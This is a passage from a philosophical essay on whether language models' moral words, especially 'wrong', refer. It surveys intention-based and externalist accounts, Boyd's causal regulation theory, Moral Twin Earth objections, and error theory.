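The same thing happens to moral words. The first people to call a skateboard trick "wicked" had learned the word from speakers who used it for evil. They weren't accusing anyone of evil, presumably because they meant to praise the trick. It is hard to see what would have made their "wicked" a new word, rather than a misuse of the old one, if they had had no intentions.

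### How much the condition demands

Mandelkern and Linzen separate a thick version of the intention condition from two thinner ones. On the thick version, a speaker refers to something only if she intends her word to pick out whatever fits a cluster of her substantive beliefs about it. Luke is a counterexample, since he refers to Peano even though his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. The thick version also fails for "wrong". If a man believes that wrong acts are the ones that anger his ancestors, his word would refer to those acts, and a neighbour who thinks ancestors are irrelevant to wrongness couldn't contradict him.

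The weaker versions require only that the speaker intend her word to refer to whatever its history in her community has made it refer to. If she has to reflect on reference and speech communities to do this, the condition is still too strong. A four-year-old who protests that it's wrong to take her spade is plainly talking about wrongness, though she has never thought about reference or speech communities.

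The remaining version of the requirement is implicit. The speaker needs some representation of herself as one of a community of speakers, and an intention to go along with the word's history there, but she needn't be able to put this into words. Children can meet this requirement, but ants can't. Mandelkern and Linzen think models are a much harder case. One reason to think models can have intentions is that we readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup. A model may also learn to represent writers' communicative intentions because doing so helps it predict the next word. But intending might require consciousness, a grasp of other minds, or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

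The point about prediction is weaker than it looks. A model that predicts that a preacher will call gambling wrong may have represented what the preacher intends by the word, but it doesn't follow that the model intends anything by it. A biographer, for example, can represent someone's intentions without sharing them.

Koch proposes that a model's design can stand in for the intention, which would make the question of intentions unnecessary. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch defends this proposal against Green's objection that models and people use words too differently. Koch argues that people's intentions matter because they can choose to continue a practice or drop it, whereas a model has no such choice because its makers built it to continue the practice in its training text, and the mechanism it uses to do so is irrelevant. Koch also argues that Green doesn't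 avoid the question of intentions by relying on Austin's phatic acts. Austin defined these as uttering words *as* belonging to a certain vocabulary, which seems to require an intention. For example, a speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't uttered the word "go", however good her grammar is.

Koch seems right about the cough, but his own argument has a gap for moral words. Even if a model can't choose to depart from the practice, the people who deploy it can choose for it. A company might instruct its chatbot to call a customer's conduct wrong only when it breaches the terms of service, and the chatbot's "wrong" would then be rather like the skateboarders' "wicked".

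### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an output means something only if the right kind of intention is behind it. They accept that implicit intentions would be enough, but they think models can't plausibly have even these, and conclude that models' outputs are meaningless.

The case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to be talking about that, which would make her sentence true. But most people will judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention, not the most reasonable interpretation, determines what "bat" means here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same pattern in "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old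 who is 130 centimetres tall. The sentence is true if he is compared with boys his age and false if he is compared with people in general, and the speaker's intention normally settles which comparison applies.

The same argument applies to "wrong." "It was wrong to sell the house" may mean that selling it was immoral or that it was a financial mistake. We could ask a human speaker which she meant. If a model produces the sentence without context that settles the meaning, neither reading is correct on this view.

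They then generalise. The same written marks could mean something in infinitely many possible languages, and English conventions give only one interpretation, so something has to connect a particular use of the marks to English. They think the speaker's intention does this, though she can't use a word to mean something her audience has no chance of recognising.

For the second premise, they explain what an implicit intention is. A speaker has a stock of concepts that correspond to her words, and she intends to communicate a thought, in the implicit sense, when that thought explains why she utters the sentence. They give several reasons for doubting that anything like this goes on inside a model:

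- The software that prepares text for a model cuts it into pieces for efficiency, and these often aren't units of meaning.
- Each piece gets the same numerical code whatever it means, so "bat" the animal and "bat" the equipment look alike.
- The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it records that this time the data are language.
- Training rewards predicting the next piece, so any intention the model had would be an intention to predict.
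- Asked for the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita would remember facts about the subway and then put them into words. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, picks one partly at random, and repeats.

A language model represents a word the same way regardless of its meaning only at the first step of processing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems gave "bank" one fixed string of numbers for both rivers and finance, and that current models replace that string, layer by layer, with one that depends on the surrounding words. So a model's internal states differ with the meaning. How a model was trained doesn't settle what it can intend either, since evolution selected people for leaving descendants and they intend many other things.

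In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea raises a more general problem for such arguments. People have intentions, even though a true description of their neurons firing doesn't mention any, so leaving intentions out of a true description of number-crunching doesn't show that the machine has none. This doesn't establish that models have intentions, but the second premise needs a reason why meaning can arise from neurons and not from these networks, and the list above doesn't really give one.

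### What they say to externalists

An externalist might deny the first premise by arguing that a word's history can take the place of an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the underlying principle Weak Deference. On this principle, a use of a word has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the word by interacting with a community that has a history of using it for the things it conventionally applies to. They attribute the principle to Mandelkern and Linzen, whose published article is more cautious.

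They answer that externalism doesn't imply Weak Deference, and that Kripke, himself an externalist, also required a deferential intention. Without that requirement, Weak Deference implies that the aardvark's owner is talking about the emperor whenever he calls his pet, since he acquired "Napoleon" by interacting with people who used it for the emperor. On their own account, a reader of a bad mathematics website defers in using "Peano" because she formed a concept from reading the site, and this concept explains her later uses. If she then called an aardvark "Peano", it would take a second concept to explain those uses.

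This is a good objection to Weak Deference, but not to Koch, who doesn't rely on that principle.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why chatbots' replies seem meaningful. They say that readers supply the meaning themselves by pretending, usually without noticing, that a competent speaker wrote the text. They call the result "ersatz meaning". If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model's reply mentions a bat, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and obviously false. Choosing the interpretation most likely to teach us something is sensible and often gives us knowledge. But on their view a reader can't misunderstand the reply, because it has no meaning of its own.

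On this account a model's "wrong" refers to nothing, even if the human word does refer. The policy for readers also works less well here than it does with bats. Suppose two sisters, one devout and the other a utilitarian, each ask a chatbot about their brother's broken promise and read that it was wrong. The first may take this to mean that he sinned and the second that he did harm, and both will think the chatbot agrees with them. No question like the one about mammals rules out either reading. Some people probably do read chatbots this way. But people also read one another's moral remarks this way, and we don't conclude that the remarks had no meaning.

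### Meaning without intentions of one's own

Grindrod borrows Emma Borg's idea that intentions may have been needed to set up linguistic conventions but not each time someone follows one. He then finds two theories of language on which following a convention doesn't require intentions.

The first adapts Gareth Evans's account of names. On this account, every name has a naming practice, a body of information about the bearer that circulates in a community and may be partly false. Producers of the practice deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information or correct it. Consumers only store information from the practice, but they still use the name in the full sense, as we do with names of the dead. Grindrod argues that models are consumers. Even models that have not been fine-tuned can identify "Barbara" in a sentence as a person and "NHS" as an organisation, which is the sort of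 information a naming practice contains. Evans also required an intention to take part in the practice, mainly to deal with ambiguous names. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that the surrounding text, including text that comes later, might resolve the ambiguity instead.

Grindrod doesn't discuss moral words, so applying his view to "wrong" means extending it. A model can certainly be a consumer of the word, since it has stored that wrong acts invite blame, call for apology, and include theft and betrayal. But it is doubtful whether there are any producers. Peano's family and colleagues met Peano, but it is disputed whether anybody meets wrongness, as opposed to meeting thieves and traitors. If people do, perhaps when a friend betrays them, then the model's "wrong" refers by way of their encounters. If nobody does, then everyone who has ever used the word is a consumer, as with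 the name of a ghost, and the word refers to nothing whether a model or a person uses it.

The second theory, Ruth Millikan's, holds that a word or grammatical form survives because speakers and hearers both gain from its having a certain effect, and that each new use inherits this function from earlier ones. Some devices perform their function by mapping onto the world. A bee's dance gets other bees to fly to nectar by corresponding to the nectar's location, so the dance is incorrect if the nectar is elsewhere. Similarly, an English declarative sentence produces beliefs by corresponding to a possible state of affairs. A use can have its function without any accompanying state of mind. Grindrod holds that a model's words belong to the same lineage because past functions help explain why the model produces them, but don't help explain an ant's trail.

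The word "wrong" has surely survived partly because it discourages certain conduct and helps people know whom to avoid. If it does this by mapping onto a property that acts have, then the model's "wrong" inherits the mapping and refers. If it does this more directly, as "Stop!" does, the model inherits a word with a function but no referent. Grindrod sets expressivist kinds of meaning aside, so his argument for names can't decide between these possibilities. It does offer a way for the model's word to refer exactly when the human word does, without the model intending anything.

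In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald reach a similar conclusion using the example of a photocopier. If a page about Shakespeare comes loose from its binding and blows into a malfunctioning copier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Its reference is derivative, meaning that it depends on the reference of the original, which was written by someone with beliefs and intentions. Individual words in a model's output could be derivative in the same way. A sentence needs more than derivative words, because a program that drew words at random might by luck print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", and that string would be no more a sentence than shapes in a sand dune. They argue that models differ from such a program because they are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible. A model trained on gibberish will produce gibberish.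 Sensitivity to grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible.

Mandelkern and Linzen describe this as the view that models' words refer even though models are outside our speech community. The argument doesn't depend on whether models are members, since a photocopier doesn't belong to any community.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning but deny that models resemble copiers. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and outputs. They conclude that the model can't be sensitive to intelligibility, only to statistical stand-ins for it. This argument doesn't seem to work. The community's texts are intelligible to its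 members, and presumably the model's outputs are too. A photocopier would also behave identically in both communities, though its copies would have different meanings in each. An externalist expects this, because two speakers can be alike on the inside and refer to different things.

On this view, a model's "wrong" has a derivative meaning. Reference is restricted to nouns only by stipulation, and the model's "wrongness" would presumably refer if our noun does. The comparison with copying breaks down when a model writes a new sentence. A photocopied letter calling a man's conduct wrong condemns him because its author did. When a model writes a new sentence about a particular brother and a particular promise, its words are copied from earlier uses, but perhaps nobody has ever condemned that brother.

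### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for the person and give true facts under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed when the Terror ended. "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably no training text uses that name for him, so the model probably didn't copy the reference. In a harder version of the task, a model has to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe it, so that the things named are new too.

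They consider four places where a human intention might come in, and have doubts about each:

- **Raters in post-training.** Models without that training could probably do the task too.
- **The makers.** A thermometer can indicate a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, thanks to what its makers intended the numbers to mean. But if two teams built the same model, one of them merely to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the other team's model produced meaningful names.
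- **The user.** The same prompt might have come from a random process.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising, but a reader could make equally good sense of words that the wind had written in sand.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives more weight to the makers' intentions. It denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that the outputs can still have meaning and truth-value. Its subtitle mentions design intention and derivative reference, which suggests an attractive way of meeting Kripke's condition for "wrong". The people who build a chatbot surely intend its "wrong" to mean what the word ordinarily means, so there is a deferential intention, though it isn't the model's. The example of the two teams counts against this only if one shares the intuition that both models must be alike.

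The alternative is that the model has intentions. Some philosophers of mind, called interpretationists, hold that having an intention or a belief is just behaving in ways that are well explained by attributing one. The simplest explanation of the "Marion Starlight" text is that the model meant Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald therefore argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should take such cases as evidence that models have intentions. The cases aren't evidence that models are especially clever, they say, since rabbits and spiders may have intentions too.

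This one case is modest evidence. The invented name came with a description, and Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by describing its bearer. The words in the description would inherit their reference, and the model may need no further intention. The same holds for moral words. If asked for a word for promising something to a person who is sure to forget it, a model might coin "mistpledging" and add that mistpledging is a petty kind of wrong. The new word would get its reference from the old words in the description, and the truth of the added remark would depend on what "wrong" refers to.

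Interpretationism matters more for existing words. On this view, if the best explanation of how a model uses "wrong" is that it is trying to use the word as other speakers do, then it implicitly intends to do so, and there is no need to debate what could substitute for that intention.

### Whom a user of "wrong" defers to

Intending to use a word as others do achieves little unless their use determines what the word refers to. Putnam's "elm" example works because botanists can tell elms from beeches. If a speaker who can't tell them apart points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he says something false, and the botanists' use explains why.

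Suppose a man sees his neighbour mowing the lawn on a Sunday and says, "That's wrong." Many people will think he has said something false, but it's hard to find an expert who could correct him as the botanist could correct the first speaker. A judge can tell him whether mowing is legal, but he may reply that he wasn't talking about the law. A priest's ruling will carry weight with him only if he belongs to the priest's church. Moral philosophers know the arguments better than most people do, but they disagree with one another about the fundamental theories. We also have no independent way to identify moral experts. We can test a botanist's skill by growing the seed, but we can check a supposed moral expert only against further moral opinions, usually our own.

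Philosophers debate a related practice called moral deference, which means accepting that an act is wrong because somebody else says so. Few people object when a man calls a tree an elm on a botanist's word, but many are uneasy about a man who gives up meat only because a friend told him that eating it is wrong, and who can offer no reason of his own. Pessimists about moral deference say that he lacks something morality requires, such as an understanding of why the act is wrong. Optimists attribute the unease to the difficulty of knowing whom to trust. They point out that someone who knows he is biased against his brother-in-law may do well to accept a friend's judgement of how he has treated the man.

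Both sides assume that the man who gave up meat has come to believe the same thing as his friend. So his "wrong" already has the same reference as hers before he understands any of her reasons. Deferring about what a word refers to is therefore different from deferring about which things it applies to, though the two go together in the case of "elm". A daughter who rejects nearly all her parents' moral verdicts must still use "wrong" with the same reference as they do, or she wouldn't be contradicting them.

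Moral speakers can therefore refer without deferring to experts if the word has a shared referent, but they can't rely on experts to give it one. An intention to defer would connect a person or model to the common use of "wrong", and common use would have to have settled the reference by itself.

The debate also matters for people who take moral advice from chatbots. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, if outputs aren't assertions, they aren't testimony. A user who gave up meat after reading the output "Eating meat is wrong" would then not have deferred to the chatbot, because the output made no claim. If Koch or Grindrod is right, it did make a claim he could accept, and he is in much the same position as the man with the friend, including the difficulty about whom to trust.

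### Deferring and imitating

A model could call an act wrong in exactly the cases where most people would, yet not defer to them. A vicar's parrot that squawked "wrong!" whenever the vicar was about to say it would match him perfectly without deferring to him. Someone can also defer without matching. Luke defers in using "Peano", but he says something about Peano that hardly any logician would say.

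People don't defer to majority opinion when they use the word "wrong", either. Someone who called slavery wrong in a town where nearly everybody approved of it understood the word, and was disagreeing with the neighbours while using it in the same sense they did. Such people also wrote some of the training text, so a model that has fully learned how people use the word will sometimes produce sentences saying that most people are mistaken about what is wrong. Those sentences would make no sense if "wrong" just meant "condemned by most people". Training that rewarded only agreement with the majority's verdicts would put less pressure on a model to distinguish what is wrong from what most people condemn.

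Speakers who defer respond to correction differently from speakers who only imitate. When a botanist tells Putnam that his elm is a beech, he withdraws the claim, but he wouldn't withdraw it merely because a passing child disagreed. A model would be behaving like a deferring speaker if it gave up a use of "wrong" on learning that the use didn't match what people generally mean by the word, but kept it when a single user simply insisted otherwise. A model that adopted whatever use it had met most recently would only be imitating. An interpretationist would count passing this test as evidence of an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the model had merely learned more statistics, but they would then have to say what more a child does in taking correction.

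People may also begin to pick up their use of moral words from models. *Technohybridism* (2026) observes that the debate has asked how models get meaning from a community but neglected how their outputs change the community's practices. Deference could then become circular, with users following models that learned from users. If this happened with "elm", a botanist could break the circle by examining a tree.

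## What human moral words refer to, and whether a model can inherit it

A botanist can correct people's use of "elm" because elms exist no matter what anyone calls them. It is much less clear that "wrong" refers to something that exists independently in this way, and the case for inheritance doesn't show that it does. It supports only the claim that if a model's "wrong" inherits its reference, it refers to whatever the human word refers to, if anything.

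If the human word refers to a single property, the model's word refers to that property too, however bad the model's moral judgments are. If the human word is unsettled between several properties or refers to nothing, the same is true of the model's word. In each case, "Breaking that promise was wrong" is true in the model's output exactly when it would be true in a message between friends.

On some theories, human moral words refer only because of an ongoing process in which people apply the words, find that they were mistaken, and correct themselves. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date. On these theories, then, it matters whether the process has to continue in the model or whether a record of it is enough.

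### How a property could regulate a word

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, proposes, roughly, that a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. "Gold" is an easy example of his three main mechanisms:

- People have ways of recognising gold, such as its colour and weight, which work at least in easy cases and affect when they use the word.
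- They pass on beliefs about gold that are more or less true, for example that it doesn't rust.
- Someone who can't test a ring accepts the verdict of a jeweller who can.

Because of these mechanisms, what gold is like affects what people say about it. In Boyd's terminology, gold regulates the use of the word "gold", and the word gives its users "epistemic access" to gold, meaning that they can learn about the metal by using the word together.

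Regulation continues for as long as people use the word, unlike Kripke's baptism, which happens once at the start of a chain of use. Early speakers can be badly mistaken and still refer. Väyrynen points out in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd thinks Newton's followers were talking about mass and energy all along, although they were very wrong about space and time. Their beliefs only had to be close enough to the truth for later inquiry to improve them.

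To apply this to "good", Boyd needs a property that could regulate how people use the word. He suggests that people have important needs, including love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, and art. Within limits, meeting one of these needs helps meet the others, and some attitudes and institutions, such as mutual respect and democracy, help hold them together. On his view, goodness is this cluster of goods together with whatever holds it together, and an act is good to the extent that it promotes them. Health is similarly a cluster of features that usually go together, and in some borderline cases no medical discovery would settle whether a person is healthy. Boyd accepts that some moral questions may likewise have no answer.

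On Boyd's account, people learn about goodness by observation, which includes introspection and sympathy. They see how lives go under different arrangements and change what they call good. He thinks nobody could fully see the moral peculiarity of slavery until people had learned something about the value of democracy from the first limited democracies. He grants that most people have probably believed that morality rests on God's will, which he considers a serious mistake. But people can learn about a subject while being wrong about its basis, as biologists before Darwin learned a great deal of anatomy while believing that God designed animals.

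Boyd claims only to show that such a view is plausible. He also concentrates on "good", because he takes notions like obligation and justice to be derivative. Extending the account to "wrong" requires a further claim, perhaps that an act is wrong if it does serious and unnecessary damage to the cluster. Sayre-McCord's *Good on Twin Earth* (1997) gives a rival account, on which moral words refer to the kinds that matter to normative theory rather than to causal explanation. Moral theory, not psychology or biology, would then have to identify those kinds.

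Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, quote David Brink's objection to causal theories of reference. If later speakers inherit the reference of "wrong" from the people who introduced it, then we should apparently settle disputes about the word by researching what those people had in mind, not by moral argument. The objection seems even stronger for language models, since it suggests that we could find out what is wrong by searching the training text. Brogaard and Slote reply on Boyd's behalf that nobody deliberately introduced the moral words. Human needs shaped their use, mostly without anyone noticing, and working out what we really need is itself a substantial ethical question. A simpler reply is that history may determine which liquid "water" refers to, but chemists still had to study the liquid to discover what it is.

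### Whether pretraining preserves regulation

Boyd's theory is about human speakers, so applying it to a language model extends it. Pretraining clearly passes on beliefs, or at least the sentences that express them. It also produces something like recognition, because a pretrained model that reads a description of a theft will often continue with "wrong". But a person can recognise a theft by seeing it, while the model depends on someone having described it, and the writer has often made the moral judgement already. For example, "He pocketed her wages" and "He kept the money" may report the same act, but the first suggests more strongly that it was wrong.

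A finished pretrained model lacks the tendency to improve over time. Suppose that by 2060 people come to see that some practice nearly everyone accepts today is gravely wrong. A model whose weights have not changed since 2026 would probably still call the practice acceptable. What happens to the people affected by the practice would, with luck, change how we use "wrong", but it would not change how the model uses it. Pretraining therefore preserves a record of regulation up to a certain date, while the regulation itself happens outside the model.

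I don't think this prevents inheritance.

An encyclopaedia printed in 1890 doesn't reflect later discoveries about atoms, yet its "atom" still refers to atoms, which is why we can say that it was mistaken to call them indivisible. Boyd's condition applies to a community's coordinated use of a word, so individual speakers and documents needn't satisfy it by themselves. A model trained only on English text from before 1800 would presumably defend slavery more often than one trained on recent text. On Boyd's theory, the older model's "wrong" would refer to the same property as ours, but that model would make more mistakes about the property.

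A model can draw on regulation that people carry out, but a pretrained model can't replace it. Suppose people stopped maintaining the practice, and later generations learned their moral words entirely from a 2026 model and never disputed its answers. Nothing would then tend to make their moral talk more accurate, and on Boyd's theory it would eventually become doubtful whether their "wrong" still referred.

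### Moral Twin Earth

The best-known objection to Boyd comes from a series of papers that includes *Troubles on moral twin earth* (Horgan and Timmons, 1992). Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet almost exactly like ours, whose people use "good", "right" and "wrong" much as we do. They use these words to judge actions and institutions and to reason about well-being. They usually act on these judgements and treat them as especially important in deciding what to do.

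The difference lies in what regulates the words. As Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, relates, the stipulation is that properties described by some consequentialist theory, on which the results of acts are what matter, regulate moral words on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, properties described by a deontological theory do so, for example whether an act treats people merely as means. The twins differ from us in this way because they feel guilt more strongly than we do and sympathy less strongly. The argument then runs:

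1. According to the causal theory, a moral word refers to the natural property that regulates its use.
2. Different properties regulate "right" on Earth and "right" on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So, according to the causal theory, the two words refer to different properties. An Earthling who calls an act right and a twin who says it isn't right don't contradict each other.
4. Intuitively, they do contradict each other.
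5. So the causal theory is false of moral words.

The argument for the fourth step contrasts "right" with "water". An Earthling who insists that the twins' water is H2O will drop the claim on learning that XYZ regulates the twins' word, because no disagreement remains. But a consequentialist Earthling who learns that a deontological property regulates the twins' "right" will still say that we ought to maximise happiness and that the twins are mistaken.

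Brogaard and Slote describe a version by Brink that needs no second planet. On Earth, one man comes from a hedonist country and another from a Kantian one. A dictator will shoot ten people unless a bystander shoots one of them. The hedonist says it would be right for the bystander to shoot, and the Kantian says it wouldn't. If their words refer to different properties, they don't disagree about the same thing, like two people who argue about a bank when one means the riverbank and the other means the building.

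Freiman explains why Horgan and Timmons think the argument generalises. Either a theory of moral reference leaves several incompatible properties as candidates, which makes reference indeterminate, or it uses local facts to pick one, and then a twin case will show that it picks different properties in different places. A realist could say that the words share a meaning but have different referents, but then the same moral judgement might be true for us and false for speakers in the twin case.

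Even if the Moral Twin Earth argument succeeds, it would refute only Boyd's account of what the model inherits, not the conditional about models. Inheritance requires that sharing a chain of use is *enough* for sharing a referent. Moral Twin Earth is supposed to show that sharing a regulating property isn't *necessary* for sharing a referent, since two words with different regulators could still refer to the same thing.

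### Whether the judgement is good evidence

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people have the Moral Twin Earth intuition but denies that it is evidence about what "right" means. In Putnam's case, English speakers judge whether their own word "water" applies to XYZ. In Horgan and Timmons's case, they judge whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of theirs, and nobody is a competent speaker of that language. Someone can use "elm" competently without knowing which similarities in use would make a foreign word a translation of it.

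Dowell adds that children pick up moral words early, and that they learn words in general quickly and from poor evidence. The average child knows about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, many learned from a single encounter. It is hard to believe that learning "wrong" also gives a child the skills of a linguist translating an unknown language.

This seems right about children, but it may prove too much. Travellers have often had to work out which words in an unfamiliar language were the moral ones, presumably by noticing what people praised, blamed and felt guilty about. They could make mistakes, but we wouldn't usually call their judgements worthless. Jorn Sonderholm has also tried to discredit the intuition, and Horgan and Timmons defend it against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

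Others think that the case falls apart once someone fills in the details. According to Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, it depends on why the twins differ from us. On one way of filling in the story they really agree with us, and on the other they aren't making moral judgements at all. Väyrynen argues for something similar from Boyd's requirement that a word give its users a way of learning about its referent. Suppose that both communities go on reasoning about what is "good". If their uses converge, they were probably talking about one property all along, and Boyd can agree that they disagreed about it. If their uses never converge, even without bias or bad luck, then at least one of these must be false:

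- "Good" plays the same role in both communities.
- Both started with beliefs near enough to the truth about goodness.
- Both use comparably reliable methods.

Väyrynen thinks that if any of these fails, it is no longer clear that the two words refer to the same property. He doesn't try to establish Boyd's requirement itself. The reply also assumes that moral goodness exists for the communities to approach or miss, which a realist will grant.

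Another approach accepts that the words refer to different properties and explains the disagreement some other way. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) proposes combining naturalism about moral judgements with an expressivist account of the final "ought" that comes just before action. On this view, the two sides could still conflict over what to do.

Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, argue that people who mean different things by a moral word can still disagree, because their beliefs conflict. They defend analytic naturalism, on which "obligatory" refers to whatever best fits the word's role in a community's shared moral outlook, so communities with different outlooks may mean different things by it. In their example, Sonya of Earthrealm says that giving to charity is obligatory and Kano of Outworld says that it isn't, and both may be speaking truly. But Sonya also believes that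 there are usually weighty reasons to give to charity that have nothing to do with self-interest, and Kano believes that there aren't. They can't both be right about that, so they disagree.

Elliott and Isserow support this with simpler cases. If Kano says it's fine to "torture" puppies, and the word means "play with" on Outworld, his dispute with Sonya is merely verbal. If he says it's fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, and "conscious" means "able to speak" there, he and Sonya have misunderstood each other but still disagree, because some conscious beings can speak. So the intuition that two speakers disagree doesn't show that their words have the same reference.

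That is a convincing account of disagreement, but it allows both moral claims to be true, which may disappoint anyone who hoped that moral words had a single subject matter. Some philosophers try to recover one by arguing that both communities' words refer to the same property because that property is privileged. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, also thinks that Horgan and Timmons's argument fails, but holds that Boyd's semantics has other serious problems.

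### One person and one word

Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids the question of disagreement. In its example, you are an astronaut who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse doesn't know whether you come from C-Earth, where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, or D-Earth, where treating people as ends in themselves does. She asks whether it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, and you say it is. She then learns that your ship came from C-Earth, so the crash must have damaged your moral judgement.

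Sinhababu thinks the natural answer is that you should not conclude it is right to push the man off the bridge, even if you learn that the property regulating your community's word "right" applies to pushing him. By contrast, if you had said that water was H2O, and then learned that you had brain damage and that XYZ regulated your community's word, you would accept that water was XYZ. Dowell's objection doesn't apply to the moral case, which requires only a judgement in your own words about pushing a man off a bridge. Sinhababu adds that anyone tempted by consequentialism can instead imagine coming from a planet where the regulating property makes "right" apply to killing strangers.

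In his other case, sexist, racist and classist values win out in politics and may turn out to have been the strongest influence on moral concepts over all of history. He argues that the causal theory would then imply that sexism, racism and classism are right.

Many people are uneasy about accepting any moral claim on somebody else's word, and the astronaut may resist the nurse's news partly for that reason, without having any view about reference. This can't be the whole explanation, since hardly anyone would start to approve of killing strangers after a little more reflection. Boyd could say that prejudice distorts moral judgement and so isn't a regulating property in his sense. But he would need a way to tell distortion from regulation that doesn't assume we already know what "right" refers to. It isn't obvious that his definition provides one, because if prejudice had prevailed, people's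 use of "right" might have tended to become more accurate about whatever served the dominant group.

A model trained in the world that Sinhababu fears would produce fluent defences of the dominant group. Many of these defences would be true if the causal theory were correct. If Sinhababu is correct, they would be false, and the model's "right" might still refer to the same property as ours.

### Two models

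Horgan and Timmons wrote about people, but their case can be extended to models. Suppose that two countries have had little contact. The use of "wrong" is regulated in one by the happiness that acts cause or prevent, and in the other by whether acts deceive or coerce anyone. Each country trains a model on its own writing. A user tells both models about a nurse who lied to a dying man, telling him that his estranged son had forgiven him. The man died comforted. The first country's model replies that the lie was permissible, and the second country's model replies that it was wrong.

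If regulation determines reference and the models inherit it, both replies are true, because the lie made nobody unhappy but did deceive somebody. The replies don't conflict, since the two models use the same moral word to refer to different things. Most readers will probably still feel that one of the models must be mistaken.

That feeling is weaker evidence here than in the human case. When an Earthling learns what regulates the twins' word and goes on arguing, this suggests she thought she and the twins were talking about the same thing. A model that goes on arguing may only be imitating the many people in its training text who refused to give in during similar arguments. Horgan and Timmons also stipulate that the twins normally act on their moral judgements. A model that carries out tasks might refuse to help with the lie, and two such models could then conflict over what to do, but a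 model that only answers questions needn't have any tendency to act on its moral judgements.

Elliott and Isserow's explanation doesn't carry over easily to models either. It requires conflicting beliefs, and Koch, for example, defends inherited reference while assuming that models have no beliefs. Two models without beliefs can't disagree about anything. Their sentences could still contradict each other, but only if their words refer to the same property, which is what the intuition was supposed to establish.

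Some sense of conflict remains, probably because of the reader. Suppose a hospice worker wondering whether to tell a similar lie reads both replies. She can't follow both, and she will naturally take each model's "wrong" in her own sense. If the models had instead disagreed about whether water contains hydrogen because one learned from Putnam's Earth and the other from his Twin Earth, she would be satisfied to learn where each got the word "water". But learning where they got "wrong" would still leave her wondering whether to lie.

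So the case with models doesn't strengthen the argument against Boyd. If the people of the two countries were talking about one property, then by inheritance the models' sentences are about that property too, and one of those sentences is false. If the people weren't, both sentences may be true. Finding out which is the case requires studying the people.

Actual models are not much like this pair, because developers train them on overlapping text from societies that have argued with one another for centuries. Väyrynen notes that even on Moral Twin Earth the two communities have contact with both properties, because many acts have both. Freiman defends an Aristotelian view on which "good" works like "big". A big ant is big for an ant, and a morally good person is good as a human being, so facts about human beings fix the reference of "good". On that view, two models that learned the word from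 members of one species would presumably refer to the same property. If two present-day chatbots give different verdicts on the nurse's lie, the most likely explanation is that at least one has made a mistake, not that their words refer to different properties.

### If the human word is empty

The human word may also refer to nothing. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued that objective moral properties would be very strange. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, for instance in who gets hurt, and he found it mysterious that moral facts should depend on other facts like this. Realists reply that such dependence is common, as when facts about minds depend on facts about brains. Horgan and Timmons, who revive Mackie's challenge, answer that any such dependence ought to have an explanation. Boyd's theory would supply one, since it identifies goodness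 with a natural property, but Horgan and Timmons's thought experiment is supposed to rule his theory out.

The failure of Boyd's theory wouldn't by itself show that "wrong" refers to nothing. Brogaard and Slote, who also reject the theory, hold that an act is wrong when it shows that the agent lacks empathy, and that we can know this without empirical research. If they are right, a model's "wrong" could inherit that property as its referent even if the model has no empathy itself.

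If the error theorists are right, though, the people who wrote the training text were using a word with no referent when they wrote "wrong", and the model inherits that word. A model trained only on the chemistry of 1770 would write competently about phlogiston, but more chemistry from 1770 would not make its word refer. Similarly, more moral writing, a better network, or a body that could see and touch things would not make "wrong" refer.

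If nothing is wrong, then the lie in the nurse example wasn't wrong, and the model that called it permissible seems to have been correct. By the same reasoning, a model that called every massacre permissible would be right every time. An error theorist can avoid this by saying that "permissible" is also a moral word, one that implies the act meets some moral standard. If there are no such standards, "permissible" is as empty as "wrong", and neither reply about the nurse is true.

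An error theorist could still prefer one model to another. The word "wrong" might be useful even if it refers to nothing, for example because it discourages cruelty, and a model that applied it to massacres would then be more useful than one that applied it to left-handedness. But on this view the more useful model wouldn't be any more accurate about what is wrong.

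## Reference fixed by training on labelled moral cases

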